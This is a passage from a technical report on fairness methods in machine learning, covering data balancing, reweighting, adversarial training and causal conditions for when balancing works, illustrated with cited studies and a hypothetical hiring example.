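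The two kinds of method differ in who has to cooperate. A distributional method produces a dataset that someone else can use without knowing anything about fairness, while an algorithmic method requires control over training. The two can still share an objective, because weighting the data and constraining the learner can lead to the same weighted loss. The distinction is also a poor guide to what a large network will learn. Copying records and discarding them are both distributional, but in a network that fits all its data, the effect of copying can fade like that of a loss weight, while discarding can permanently move the decision boundary.

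## What each kind cannot repair on its own

Reweighting and resampling balance only what someone has recorded. For the employer, that is the hiring decisions and the groups, so every other difference between the groups stays in the data. A better training procedure is still limited to the examples, features and labels the employer supplies.

### Balanced labels, unbalanced photographs

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing the data prevents bias amplification. They used two collections of photographs of people. COCO labels the objects in each photograph, and imSitu gives each photograph a single label for the activity, such as cooking. The researchers trained networks to predict these labels, but not anyone's gender.

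To measure the association with gender, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier, which they call an attacker, to guess a person's gender from a photograph's correct labels. In COCO, for example, the label "plate" is a clue because photographs with plates show women more often than photographs without them. The attacker's accuracy on new photographs is the *dataset leakage*. The *model leakage* is the accuracy of a second attacker that guesses from the network's predictions instead. Both attackers use equal numbers of men and women, so chance accuracy is 50%.

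The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a network makes mistakes, and random mistakes destroy information about gender. Wang and colleagues therefore flip correct labels at random until they are as inaccurate as the network's predictions, then measure the dataset leakage again. Amplification is the difference

$$\Delta=\lambda_M(a)-\lambda_D(a)$$

where a is the network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall), λ_M is the model leakage, and λ_D(a) is the leakage from labels degraded to the same score. With all the COCO photographs, these are 70.5% and 60.5%, so the amplification is 9.9 points before rounding.

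To balance the data, the researchers discarded photographs until no label occurred more than α times as often with one gender as with the other. Setting α to 1 requires each label to occur equally often with both genders, which they could only approximate on COCO because one photograph can have many labels.

| Training photographs | Number | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 score |
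|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 22,826 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 9.9 | 53.8 |
| COCO, ratio up to 2 | 15,473 | 56.8% | 64.5% | 9.7 | 52.0 |
| COCO, about equal | 6,156 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 10.4 | 42.9 |
| imSitu, all | 24,301 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| imSitu, ratio up to 2 | 19,149 | 68.2% | 75.5% | 19.7 | 36.4 |
| imSitu, equal | 14,684 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 21.6 | 33.9 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender. The predictions on COCO also revealed less, with model leakage falling by 7 points. But amplification, the gender information in the predictions beyond what the labels account for, stayed near 10 points on COCO and near 20 on imSitu.

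Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the photographs contain features that correlate with gender and that nobody has labelled. Imagine a dataset with equal numbers of men and women cooking, in which children often appear in cooking scenes. A network may learn to treat a child as evidence of cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men in the dataset as a whole, the network will predict cooking too often for women. Balancing this would require a label for children, and for everything else that differs. (The networks had also learned from another dataset, ImageNet, beforehand, and balancing COCO can't remove associations from that earlier training.)

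Such features are very common. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell men from women in altered versions of the COCO photographs. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, the classifiers scored 93.4% with whole photographs and 70.8% with a rectangle covering the person. They scored 58.0% with only the average amounts of red, green and blue in each photograph, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields. Meister and colleagues add that a clue's presence does not prove that a network trained for another task will use it.

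The balanced sets in the leakage experiment were much smaller than the originals, so the results could reflect size as well as balance. The balanced COCO set had only 27% of the photographs, and the F1 score fell by 11 points. Wang and colleagues report no unbalanced set of the same size, which would have separated the two effects. But results from their intermediate set remove much of this concern. With a ratio of up to 2, COCO kept two thirds of its photographs, and F1 fell by less than 2 points. Dataset leakage fell by 11 points, and amplification hardly changed.

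The attackers also had different kinds of input. One saw yes-or-no labels, while the other saw the network's raw scores, which give a finer number for every label. Scores can carry more information about gender than labels do, so part of the constant 10 points may come from the format. *DPA* (2024), which proposes a replacement measure, points out that although leakage works on balanced data, unlike measures that count how often gender and label occur together, it doesn't show the direction of the amplification. It can't tell whether a network uses gender to predict objects or objects to predict gender.

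Later work on COCO suggests that discarding photographs was part of the problem. In a similar experiment, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, 2024) measured an amplification of 13.4 points with ordinary training. Subsampling reduced it only to 12.2, but oversampling, which keeps every photograph, reduced it to 9.7. The researchers suspect that the loss of variety from subsampling makes a network rely more on the remaining features.

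Hirota and colleagues' own method replaces the person in each photograph with a generated man and a generated woman. This balances the background across genders, whether or not anyone has labelled what is in it. The method lowered amplification to 7.5 points and left accuracy almost unchanged, so a distributional method can clearly do more than balance the labels. Because image generators also reproduce stereotypes, such as dressing women in brighter clothes, the team generated 30 versions of each person and picked the ones that best preserved the objects and colours of the original. Some stereotypes may have survived this selection, which would help explain why amplification did not reach zero.

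Wang and colleagues' algorithmic remedy was to train the network against an adversary trained to detect gender in the network's internal representation. On COCO, this cut amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points and F1 from 53.8 to 52.5. On imSitu, amplification fell from 20.5 to 6.6 points and F1 from 40.1 to 37.9. Blacking out faces in COCO barely reduced amplification. Blacking out the whole area around each person reduced it nearly as much as the adversary did, but lowered F1 to 41.8. Using the adversary on the balanced data gave the lowest amplification, 2.5 points on COCO and 4.6 on imSitu, but F1 fell to 39.0 and 30.4.

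The adversary removes useful information along with gender. Meister and colleagues examined a version that edits the photograph itself, and 76.8% of the pixels it removed belonged to the background. An object recognizer may well need those pixels. Meister and colleagues recommend methods that use group membership openly, such as separate classifiers, over methods designed to hide it.

### A model too simple for one group

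A model that cannot represent the right rule will make mistakes even with perfect data. Suppose the employer's model can only set a pass mark on a test, which may differ between groups. Scores in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In group 0, everyone above 60 is fit for the job. In group 1, the fit people score between 40 and 90, because those above 90 get bored and leave. A pass mark of 60 makes no mistakes in group 0. The best pass mark for group 1 is 40, which is wrong about the top 10%. Neither extra data nor reweighting can reduce that error.

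Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, proves a general theorem about such cases. Let p_b be the share of people in group b, let a_b(h) be model h's average cost in that group, and let ε be the average cost outside the group divided by the average cost inside it. The cost can be an error rate or any other quantity that is never negative. The theorem's key assumption is that every model in the available class has a cost of at least a_b* in group b, where a_b* is greater than zero. It makes no assumption about the amount of data or the quality of the labels. The model's overall average cost is then

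$$a(h)=a_b(h)\,\bigl[p_b+(1-p_b)\,\varepsilon\bigr]\ \ge\ \varepsilon\,a_b^{*}\qquad\text{for }\varepsilon\le 1$$

The equality follows from the definition of an average, and the inequality holds because the bracket is at least ε. If ε is above 1, the bound has an extra factor of 1 − p_b.

In the example, a_b* is 0.1. With pass marks of 60 and 40, group 0 has no errors, so ε is 0 and the overall error rate is 4%. If the two groups have equal error rates, ε is 1 and the overall error rate is at least 10%. The employer could equalise the rates only by misjudging 10% of group 0 as well, which is levelling down.

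The theorem allows equality and quantifies the added error it requires, so it doesn't support Than's conclusion that such disparities are unavoidable whatever the data. A simple model also need not treat groups differently. If the lowest possible error rate were 10% in both groups, equality would require no added error.

The theorem also does not cover a common kind of limitation, which arises when both groups must share one pass mark. If the example is changed so that everyone above 40 in group 1 is fit, a pass mark of 40 is perfect for group 1, so a_b* is zero and the theorem is vacuous. But the only perfect pass mark for group 0 is 60, so no single pass mark suits both groups. Giving each group its own head would solve this problem, while the original problem requires a more flexible model, such as one with an upper limit as well as a pass mark.

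### Where a gap in error rates comes from

A more flexible model is the right remedy for only one source of error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts. *Noise* is the error that even the best possible rule makes with the features available, because people with identical records can turn out differently. *Bias*, in the statistical sense, is the error that comes from the difference between the best rule and the typical model, meaning the majority vote of models trained on many different samples. *Variance* is the error that comes from individual models differing from that majority. The gap between the groups is then

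$$\Gamma=\bigl|(N_0-N_1)+(B_0-B_1)+(V_0-V_1)\bigr|$$

where N, B and V are each group's noise, bias and variance. (Variance counts negatively wherever the typical model is wrong, since a random departure from it then corrects a mistake.)

For example, suppose the error rate is 8% in group 0 (6 points from noise, 1 from bias and 1 from variance) and 18% in group 1 (8, 3 and 7). The 10-point gap consists of 2 points from noise, 2 from bias and 6 from variance. More examples from group 1 would reduce its variance and could close more than half of the gap. A more flexible model could remove the 2 points from bias, although it may need more data to keep variance down. The 2 points from noise would remain until the employer measured something new about the applicants.

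Algorithmic methods can't avoid this last limit. Chen and colleagues prove that if the groups differ in noise, no model can have equal error rates unless it gets more information or adds bias or variance. In practice, adding bias or variance usually means making more mistakes about the group that is easier to predict. Reweighting can't avoid the limit either, since it adds no information about anyone.

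Than derives a similar limit from noise. The inequality is the same as for simple models, except that the best possible rule's cost in group b replaces a_b*. Another of Than's theorems, on limited data, shows that for any learner, some noise-free problem leads to an expected cost ratio of at least 1/4. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a ratio of 1 would mean perfect equality, which the bound allows.

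To estimate how much more data would help, Chen and colleagues train on samples of increasing size n and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{error}_a(n)\approx\alpha_a n^{-\beta_a}+\delta_a$$

The first term shrinks as the data grow, and δ_a is what would remain with unlimited data. On the Adult income dataset, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimate that with unlimited data this gap would be about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates about 8. An employer with 1,000 records might therefore sacrifice accuracy by imposing a fairness constraint to close a gap that more data would narrow without that loss.

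They also looked for subgroups where better features might help. Among managers and executives, the model failed to identify 41% of high-income women and 16% of high-income men. In other occupations, the rates were 54% and 46%. The available features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case a finer breakdown of managerial jobs could reduce the gap.

A group's size can be a poor guide to whether it needs better predictions. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. The predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3% of the sample, compared with 71% for white patients. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, so it would be sensible to collect more data or measure more variables for cancer patients.

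Chen and colleagues explicitly leave biased labels out of their analysis. Their method treats the recorded label as the truth, so if the employer wrongly rejected members of group 1, a model that repeats the error appears accurate.

### Labels that are wrong for one group

Biased labels can make the model more biased than the person who produced them. Suppose again that 60% of each group in the applicant table is fit, but the employer wrongly rejected 160 of the 240 fit members of group 1. Suppose also that the features show clearly who is fit but not which of the fit people the employer rejected. Recommending all 240 then contradicts the records of the 160 who were rejected, while rejecting them all contradicts only the records of the 80 who were hired. Empirical risk minimization therefore produces the blanket model from the start of the report, which rejects everyone in group 1, although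 the employer hired a third of its fit members.

The same labels then distort the evaluation. The blanket model is 92% accurate according to the records but only 76% accurate about who was actually fit. The rule that recommends everyone who is fit is 84% accurate according to the records and 100% accurate about actual fitness. An employer who relied on the records would probably think the correct rule sacrificed eight percentage points of accuracy for fairness.

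Blum and Stangl (2019) show in *Recovering from Biased Data* that a fairness constraint can lead to the correct rule even though the learner has only the biased labels. The constraint is equal opportunity, measured on the records. The correct rule recommends everyone the employer hired, so its recorded true positive rate is 100% in both groups. The blanket model breaks the constraint because its rate is 100% in group 0 and zero in group 1. To satisfy the constraint, a model that rejects all of group 1 would also have to reject everyone hired from group 0, contradicting 440 records. The correct rule contradicts only 160, so constrained training selects it.

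Real features are less clear, so Blum and Stangl let a person's true label differ from what the features indicate with probability η. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, and let ν be the share of its positive labels that someone has wrongly recorded as negative. If nobody is missing from the data, the main condition for finding the correct rule is

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\bigl[(1-\eta)(1-2\nu)-\eta\bigr]>0$$

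The first term is the evidence from the advantaged group in favour of accepting the people who look fit. The second is the evidence from the disadvantaged group, which is negative if enough of that group's labels are wrong. In the applicant table, r is 0.4 and ν is 2/3, so the condition holds as long as η is below about 0.32. A second condition, which rules out accepting everyone, is easier to satisfy here. If the disadvantaged group is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the constraint works for any ν below 1.

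Reweighting would also work in this example. Counting the 80 hired members of group 1 six times makes them outweigh the 160 fit people whom the employer rejected, so ordinary training recommends everyone in the group who looks fit. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can correct either wrong labels or missing positive examples, but it can fail when the data have both.

Scaled to 400 people, their example begins with 100 fit and 300 unfit members of group 1. Two thirds of the unfit people are missing from the records, and the employer wrongly rejected half of the fit ones. The records therefore show 50 people hired and 150 rejected, a hiring rate of 25%. This equals the true share of fit people, so weights calculated from the hiring rates would change nothing. But half of the people who look fit are now recorded as rejected, and slightly more bias would make ordinary training reject them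 all. The equal opportunity constraint still finds the correct rule, because it doesn't depend on knowing how the data became biased.

The choice of criterion matters, however. Equalized odds would exclude the correct rule in the applicant table, because the rule's false positive rate according to the records is zero in group 0 and 50% in group 1 (160 of the 320 recorded rejections). Blum and Stangl also consider demographic parity inadequate, and it does fail when positive examples are missing. If half of the 240 fit members of group 1 had never applied, the correct rule would recommend only 120 of the remaining 280 applicants, or 43%, compared with 60% of group 0. In the applicant table, though, the labels are wrong but nobody is missing, so the correct rule recommends 60% of both groups and demographic parity would recover it too.

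The result depends on assumptions that an employer can't easily check, above all that the groups truly have equal shares of fit people. If η is 0.1, and 60% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 appear fit from their features, the best possible rule has true positive rates of 93% and 69%. The constraint would then exclude that rule, even with perfect labels.

The wrong labels must also be random. If the 160 people whom the employer wrongly rejected were exactly those with a career break, a model could match every record and satisfy the constraint by rejecting every member of group 1 who had one. Nothing in the data would reveal the error, so the employer would need new judgements of those applicants.

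The theorem also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't cover a network that satisfies the constraint by memorizing its training records. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to other fairness constraints, other kinds of bias and any data distribution. The extension to any distribution requires the most accurate classifier in the available class to be both fair and robust.

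### Simple balancing against specialized methods

If the labels are right and the main problem is a strong correlation, simple balancing is hard to beat. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared balancing with specialized methods on four common benchmarks. The tasks were to recognize blond hair (CelebA), tell water birds from land birds against misleading backgrounds (Waterbirds), judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another (MultiNLI), and detect toxic comments (CivilComments). They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark. The table shows worst-group accuracy, where a group is a combination of attribute and label.

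| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Sampling groups equally often | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the best average entirely because of MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, and Idrissi and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods on any of them. A typical pass through the data took 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 with group DRO. When the researchers chose only among weakly regularized models, subsampling lost 1.5 points and group DRO lost 10.3.

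In MultiNLI, words such as "no" and "never" are correlated with contradiction, but few sentences contain them. Idrissi and colleagues think this correlation is too mild to justify discarding the data needed to remove it. Subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, or 4.4%. It keeps even less of CelebA, 3.4%, but the correlation in that dataset is strong enough to justify the loss.

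Simple balancing still required group labels in the validation data, the examples used to choose settings and decide when to stop. When Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by average accuracy instead, subsampling lost 10.4 points and group DRO lost 14.9. The four benchmarks also favour balancing, since all have large imbalances between groups and none is designed to test biased labels. Group DRO also weights groups, so the comparison is partly between fixed and changing weights.

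*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, the benchmark in which Wang and colleagues tested adversarial training and group-specific heads, reports less favourable results for balancing. Its main test used colour and grey pictures of ten kinds of object. A variant replaced the grey pictures with pictures of the same kinds of object from another collection. In a third test, networks had to recognize 34 attributes in CelebA photographs, with men and women weighted equally among the positive examples.

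| Method | Colour and grey, accuracy | Two collections, accuracy | CelebA, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 79.4% | 74.7% |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 78.6% | 77.6% |
| Adversarial training | about 84% | 73–74% | 71.9% |
| Group-specific heads | 92.0% | 83.5% | 76.3% |

On two datasets, oversampling did worse than ordinary training because the network overfitted to the few images it saw repeatedly. On CelebA, oversampling beat the group-specific heads. Wang and colleagues attribute this to CelebA's larger size, its weaker correlation and the greater visual similarity between its groups. On average, a CelebA attribute occurred with one sex 80% of the time, compared with a 95% skew in the artificial tests. For attributes more skewed than 80%, the heads always improved on ordinary training.

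Even the best method left part of the problem unsolved. The heads scored 92.4% on colour pictures, but a network trained only on colour pictures would have scored 95.1%. Wang and colleagues measured bias amplification with an older formula. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) later criticized that formula in *Directional Bias Amplification* for mixing different types of amplification and ignoring how common each group is. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence than the amplification scores.

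Adversarial training looks much better in Hirota and colleagues' later experiment on COCO. It reduced amplification from 13.4 points to 3.3, while oversampling left 9.7, group-specific heads 10.4 and group DRO 11.4. Its mean average precision was 63.3%, higher than oversampling's 62.6% and the heads' 60.4%, but below ordinary training's 66.4%. Adversarial training has an advantage on this measure of amplification, which depends on how well a classifier can guess gender from the predictions, because the adversary trains the network to prevent a similar guess. Generating new people left more amplification, 7.5 points, but kept mean average precision at 66.0%.

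## How the causal structure decides whether balancing works

Simple balancing matched specialized methods on CelebA and Waterbirds, but on COCO it left most of the amplification in place. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trace such differences to the causal structure of the data. Several causal structures can produce the same correlation between attribute and label, and balancing works for only some of them.

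### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has a point for every variable and an arrow for every direct causal influence. Two variables can be correlated even if neither influences the other. In wildlife photographs, polar bears tend to appear on snow because the Arctic has both. In the graph, a hidden variable U, the place, has arrows to both the label Y, the animal, and the background A. A classifier that learns this correlation may fail to recognize a polar bear on grass. A can also be a protected attribute such as sex, or any other feature that correlates with the label.

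Schrouff and colleagues split the input X into three parts. The first, X_label, has a causal link to the label but not to the attribute, like the pixels that show the animal. The second, X_attr, has a link only to the attribute, like the pixels that show the landscape. Features in the third, X_both, are *entangled*, meaning that they have links to both, like the colour of the fur, which depends on the animal's species and habitat. A model usually receives only the whole photograph and has to separate the parts itself.

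The direction of the arrows also matters. In handwritten digit recognition, the label causes the input, because the digit someone means to write determines the strokes. When the task is to predict whether readers will find a review helpful, the input causes the label, because readers vote after reading the text. The applicant table is of this second type, since the employer decided after looking at the applications.

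### A sufficient condition

The aim is a model that still works if the correlation between label and attribute changes. Under a *correlation shift*, the new population has the distribution

$$P'(X,Y,A)=P(X\mid Y,A)\,P'(A\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

where P is the training distribution and P′(A | Y) can be anything. Polar bears may turn up on grass more often, but polar bears on grass look the same as before. A model is *risk-invariant* if its average loss is the same in all such populations, and optimal if no other model has a lower loss in any of them.

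Joint balancing produces one member of this family, the distribution Q in which label and attribute are independent:

$$Q(X,Y,A)=P(X\mid Y,A)\,P(Y)\,P(A)$$

Schrouff and colleagues prove that the best model for Q is both risk-invariant and optimal if the original data meet two requirements:

1. Among examples with the same label, X_label carries no information about the attribute.
2. Among examples with the same attribute, X_attr and X_both carry no information about the label or about X_label.

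The proof is short. Let R stand for X_attr and X_both together. Given the two requirements, the probability of a label in the balanced data is proportional to

$$\sum_a P(X_{label}\mid Y)\,P(R\mid a)\,P(Y)\,P(a)=P(X_{label}\mid Y)\,P(Y)\,\sum_a P(R\mid a)\,P(a)$$

The sum on the right doesn't contain Y, so it is the same for every label and cancels out. The best prediction therefore uses X_label alone. A correlation shift doesn't change how X_label relates to Y, so it doesn't change the loss either.

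Schrouff and colleagues apply this to four graphs. In each of them, a hidden common cause makes the label and the attribute correlate.

| Graph | Requirement that fails | Balancing | Regularizer without balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | None | Risk-invariant and optimal | Risk-invariant and optimal |
| Input causes label | First | Risk-invariant, not optimal | Risk-invariant and optimal |
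| Label causes input, with a second attribute | Second | Neither | Neither |
| Label causes input, with entangled features | Second | Neither | Risk-invariant and optimal |

The first requirement fails in the second graph because the text of a review and the hidden variable both influence the votes. If a review gets good votes even though the hidden variable tends to lower them, the text is probably good. Among helpful reviews, text quality therefore depends on the hidden variable, and thus on the attribute that correlates with it. Statisticians call a variable with two such causes a *collider*.

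### The four graphs in experiments

Schrouff and colleagues built a dataset for each graph. For the first, they replaced the top of each MNIST image of a handwritten digit with coloured noise and trained small networks to tell whether the digit was below 5. The noise was red for 95% of the digits below 5 and 10% of the rest. For the second, they predicted the helpfulness of Amazon reviews and added a meaningless suffix to common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy". A hidden variable influenced both the suffix and the label.

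The third dataset added a green cross to the digits, on the left or the right. The cross was on the left in 20% of images of small digits and 90% of images of large digits. The balancing accounted only for colour. In the fourth dataset, the noise had one colour if the digit was large or the attribute was 1, and the other colour otherwise.

| Data used for training | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the correlation | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
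|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, correlated | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.54 |
| Digits, balanced | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.02 |
| Reviews, only classes balanced | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.54 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.06 |
| Digits with a cross, balanced | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.09 |
| Digits with entangled colour, balanced | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.55 |

The last three columns come from test data in which the colour, suffix or cross is unrelated to the label. On the plain digits, balancing worked as the theory predicts. A classifier trained to read the colour from the network's internal representation did no better than chance, so the network had apparently not learned the colour.

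On the reviews, accuracy was about the same with and without the correlation, as risk invariance requires. Schrouff and colleagues infer from the drop from 65.8% to 57.4% that the balanced model is not optimal. That comparison is unconvincing because the first model's 65.8% depends on a correlation that the second model's data lack. When both models are tested without the correlation, the balanced model is slightly better. Schrouff and colleagues' experiments with a regularizer provide stronger evidence.

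With the green cross, the network replaced one shortcut with another. The leakage from balanced COCO photographs probably has the same explanation, with unlabelled features of the scene acting as the cross did. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for reading chest X-rays that was more accurate for one sex. Resampling by sex did not help. The model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which men and women had in different proportions. Once researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

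Alloula and colleagues simulated this case with data in which an object predicts the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. A model that relies only on the object is then 15 points more accurate for the first sex. Half the patients of each sex have the disease, so sex and diagnosis are already independent, and jointly balancing on them would change nothing. Removing the disparity would require balancing on the object instead, even though the disparity is between the sexes. In their experiments on images and text, some choices of groups gave worse results than ordinary training.

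Worst-group accuracy was zero in the entangled case because of how the colours were assigned. In training, the "neither" colour appeared only with small digits, so a network could classify every digit in that colour as small without error. In the test data, that colour also appeared with large digits, and the network got every one of them wrong.

A simpler version shows why balancing can't prevent this. Suppose the input is a single number that is 1 if Y or A is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the four combinations of Y and A are equally common. An input of 1 occurs in three combinations, two of which have Y = 1, so the best prediction is 2/3. An input of 0 occurs only when Y = 0, so the best prediction is 0. When A = 1, the input is always 1 and the average prediction is 2/3. When A = 0, the input is 1 half the time and the average prediction is 1/3. The predictions therefore depend on A even though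 Y is independent of it. *Meta Learning not to Learn* (2025) gives age as a practical example, since age is often a nuisance in medical prediction but is also biologically relevant.

### Why balancing is not the same as deleting an arrow

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balanced data does not always match data from a world in which the hidden cause no longer links attribute and label and everything else is unchanged. It does for the first graph but not for the second, where the input causes the label.

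Suppose the employer has two branches, and each group has 600 applicants, half of them qualified. Everyone in group 0 applied to a branch with many vacancies, which hired all the qualified applicants and half of the others. Everyone in group 1 applied to a branch with few vacancies, which hired half of the qualified applicants and nobody else. Qualification has no relation to group, but the hiring rates are 75% and 25%. Kamiran and Calders's formula gives these weights:

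| Applicants | Original count | Weight | Balanced count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, qualified, hired | 300 | 2/3 | 200 |
| Group 0, unqualified, hired | 150 | 2/3 | 100 |
| Group 0, unqualified, rejected | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Group 1, qualified, hired | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| Group 1, qualified, rejected | 150 | 2/3 | 100 |
| Group 1, unqualified, rejected | 300 | 2/3 | 200 |

Both hiring rates are now 50%, but 200 of the 600 people in group 0 are qualified, compared with 400 of the 600 in group 1. Balancing has removed the dependence between group and hiring but created one between group and qualification. If the employer had instead assigned applicants to branches at random, half of each group would still be qualified.

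The general formula for the balanced data is

$$Q(X_{label}\mid A)=\sum_y P(X_{label}\mid A,\,y)\,P(y)$$

In group 0, two thirds of those hired and none of those rejected are qualified, and the average of the two shares is one third. In group 1, all of those hired and one third of those rejected are qualified, and the average is two thirds. The results differ because hiring is a collider. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation. Using a statistical test after balancing, they found no remaining dependence between label and attribute but a clear new one between input and attribute.

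The new dependence also distorts the predictions. In the balanced records, 83% of qualified applicants and 17% of the others were hired. With random assignment to the two branches, the rates would be 75% and 25%. A model trained on the balanced records would therefore overestimate how much a qualification improves the chance of being hired, which is one way it can fail to be optimal.

### When a regularizer makes things worse

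Suppose the employer adds a penalty for violating demographic parity. A model that recommends exactly the qualified applicants has no gap on the original records, because it recommends half of each group. On the balanced records, the same model recommends 33% of group 0 and 67% of group 1, so the penalty pushes it to rely less on qualifications. If the model has no other information, it can close the gap completely only by ignoring them.

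Schrouff and colleagues tested this on the Amazon reviews with the MMD penalty, which compares the distributions of the groups' scores. Models trained on the original data with a medium or strong penalty had nearly the same accuracy however strongly suffix and label correlated in the test data. With balanced training data, medium penalties made accuracy depend more on that correlation. Models trained on balanced data were also less accurate overall at similar penalty strengths. This is better evidence that balancing loses something when the input causes the label, because the models were tested on the same data.

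Adding a penalty to balanced data helped with the entangled digits. The graph implies a different penalty here, one that compares the groups' scores only among examples with the same label, as equalized odds does. Balancing changes how common each combination of label and attribute is, but nothing within a combination, so among images of large digits, the shapes are as unrelated to the attribute after balancing as before. The penalty discourages the model from using the colour, but not from using the useful information. With a medium penalty, worst-group accuracy improved markedly, and accuracy was similar with and without the correlation. In theory the penalty would be enough without balancing, which neither helps nor harms in this case.

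The same penalty failed on the digits with a green cross. Accuracy held up on balanced data but was low on test data without the correlation, and worst-group accuracy fell to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the network relied entirely on the cross. This result doesn't follow from the graph alone, because a network that used only the digit's shape would satisfy the penalty equally well. The failure may depend more on which solution training finds first.

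Balanced data also make the penalty look more effective than it is. If predictions are independent of the attribute within each label, and the labels are independent of the attribute, then the predictions satisfy demographic parity as well as equalized odds. But demographic parity holds only for the balanced data. If a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups, it would recommend 52% of group 0 and 24% of group 1 in the original applicant table, where the hiring rates are 60% for group 0 and 20% for group 1.

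### Diagnosing CelebA without a graph

Nobody has the full causal graph for real photographs. Schrouff and colleagues suggest diagnosing the problem by comparing the responses to each remedy, and they tried this on the blond-hair task. In their data, half of the women but about 7% of the men had blond hair. They assumed that the label causes the input and tested all models on balanced data.

| Model | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
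|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79.1% | 31.4% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 83.9% | 67.4% | 0.125 |
| Balanced data, network pre-trained on ImageNet | 87.4% | 72.6% | 0.111 |
| Original data with the MMD penalty | 81.3% | 14.6% | 0.001 |

Balancing more than doubled worst-group accuracy but left a clear gap. One possible reason is a poor internal representation, since a network can mix up parts of the input that the data keep apart. If so, pre-training on a large collection of images should have helped a great deal, but it hardly changed the equalized odds gap. Another possible reason is entangled features. In that case, the penalty should have raised worst-group accuracy, but it lowered it to about 15% while bringing the gap almost to zero. The digits with a cross had shown the same pattern, so Schrouff and colleagues conclude that a second attribute is probably involved.

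These results may not require a second attribute to explain them. The gap was near zero and accuracy in the worst combination was 15%, which suggests that the model did about equally badly on the same hair colour in both sexes (levelling down). Overall accuracy could still be 81% if most of the test photographs showed the other colour. A penalty strong enough to make the predictions nearly constant would produce this pattern. Worst-group accuracy also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The researchers searched CelebA's other labels for a likely second attribute and found no major correlation that balancing had left behind.

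### Limits of the condition, and ways around the missing graph

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so balancing can still work when a graph violates it. The reviews violated it, and balancing still reduced the equalized odds gap from 0.54 to 0.06. The theorem covers only correlation shift, and it describes the best possible model for the balanced distribution rather than one trained on a few thousand examples.

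If the correlation is real and persists when the model is used, risk invariance may be the wrong goal. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated a medical prediction task with accurate labels, in which group membership and other features both influenced the outcome. A minority made up a fifth of the population, and 13.5% of them had the disease, compared with 10% of everyone else. Applying Kamiran and Calders's weights to logistic regression narrowed the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 points to 2.1. About three quarters of that reduction came from missing more sick people in the minority, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it alone would not have revealed this harm.

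Ionescu and colleagues explain who bears the cost. In a logistic regression that includes group membership, the weights shift each group's log-odds by

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}-\ln\frac{P(Y=1\mid A=a)}{P(Y=0\mid A=a)}$$

This moves every group towards the overall rate. With two groups of different sizes, the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group usually gets the larger shift. In the simulation, the group with more disease shifted by −0.26 when it was the minority and by −0.07 when it was the majority. If doctors had instead failed to diagnose many patients in one group, that group's recorded rate would be too low, and the same shift might correct the error. The recorded data look alike whether a low rate is real or comes from missed diagnoses.

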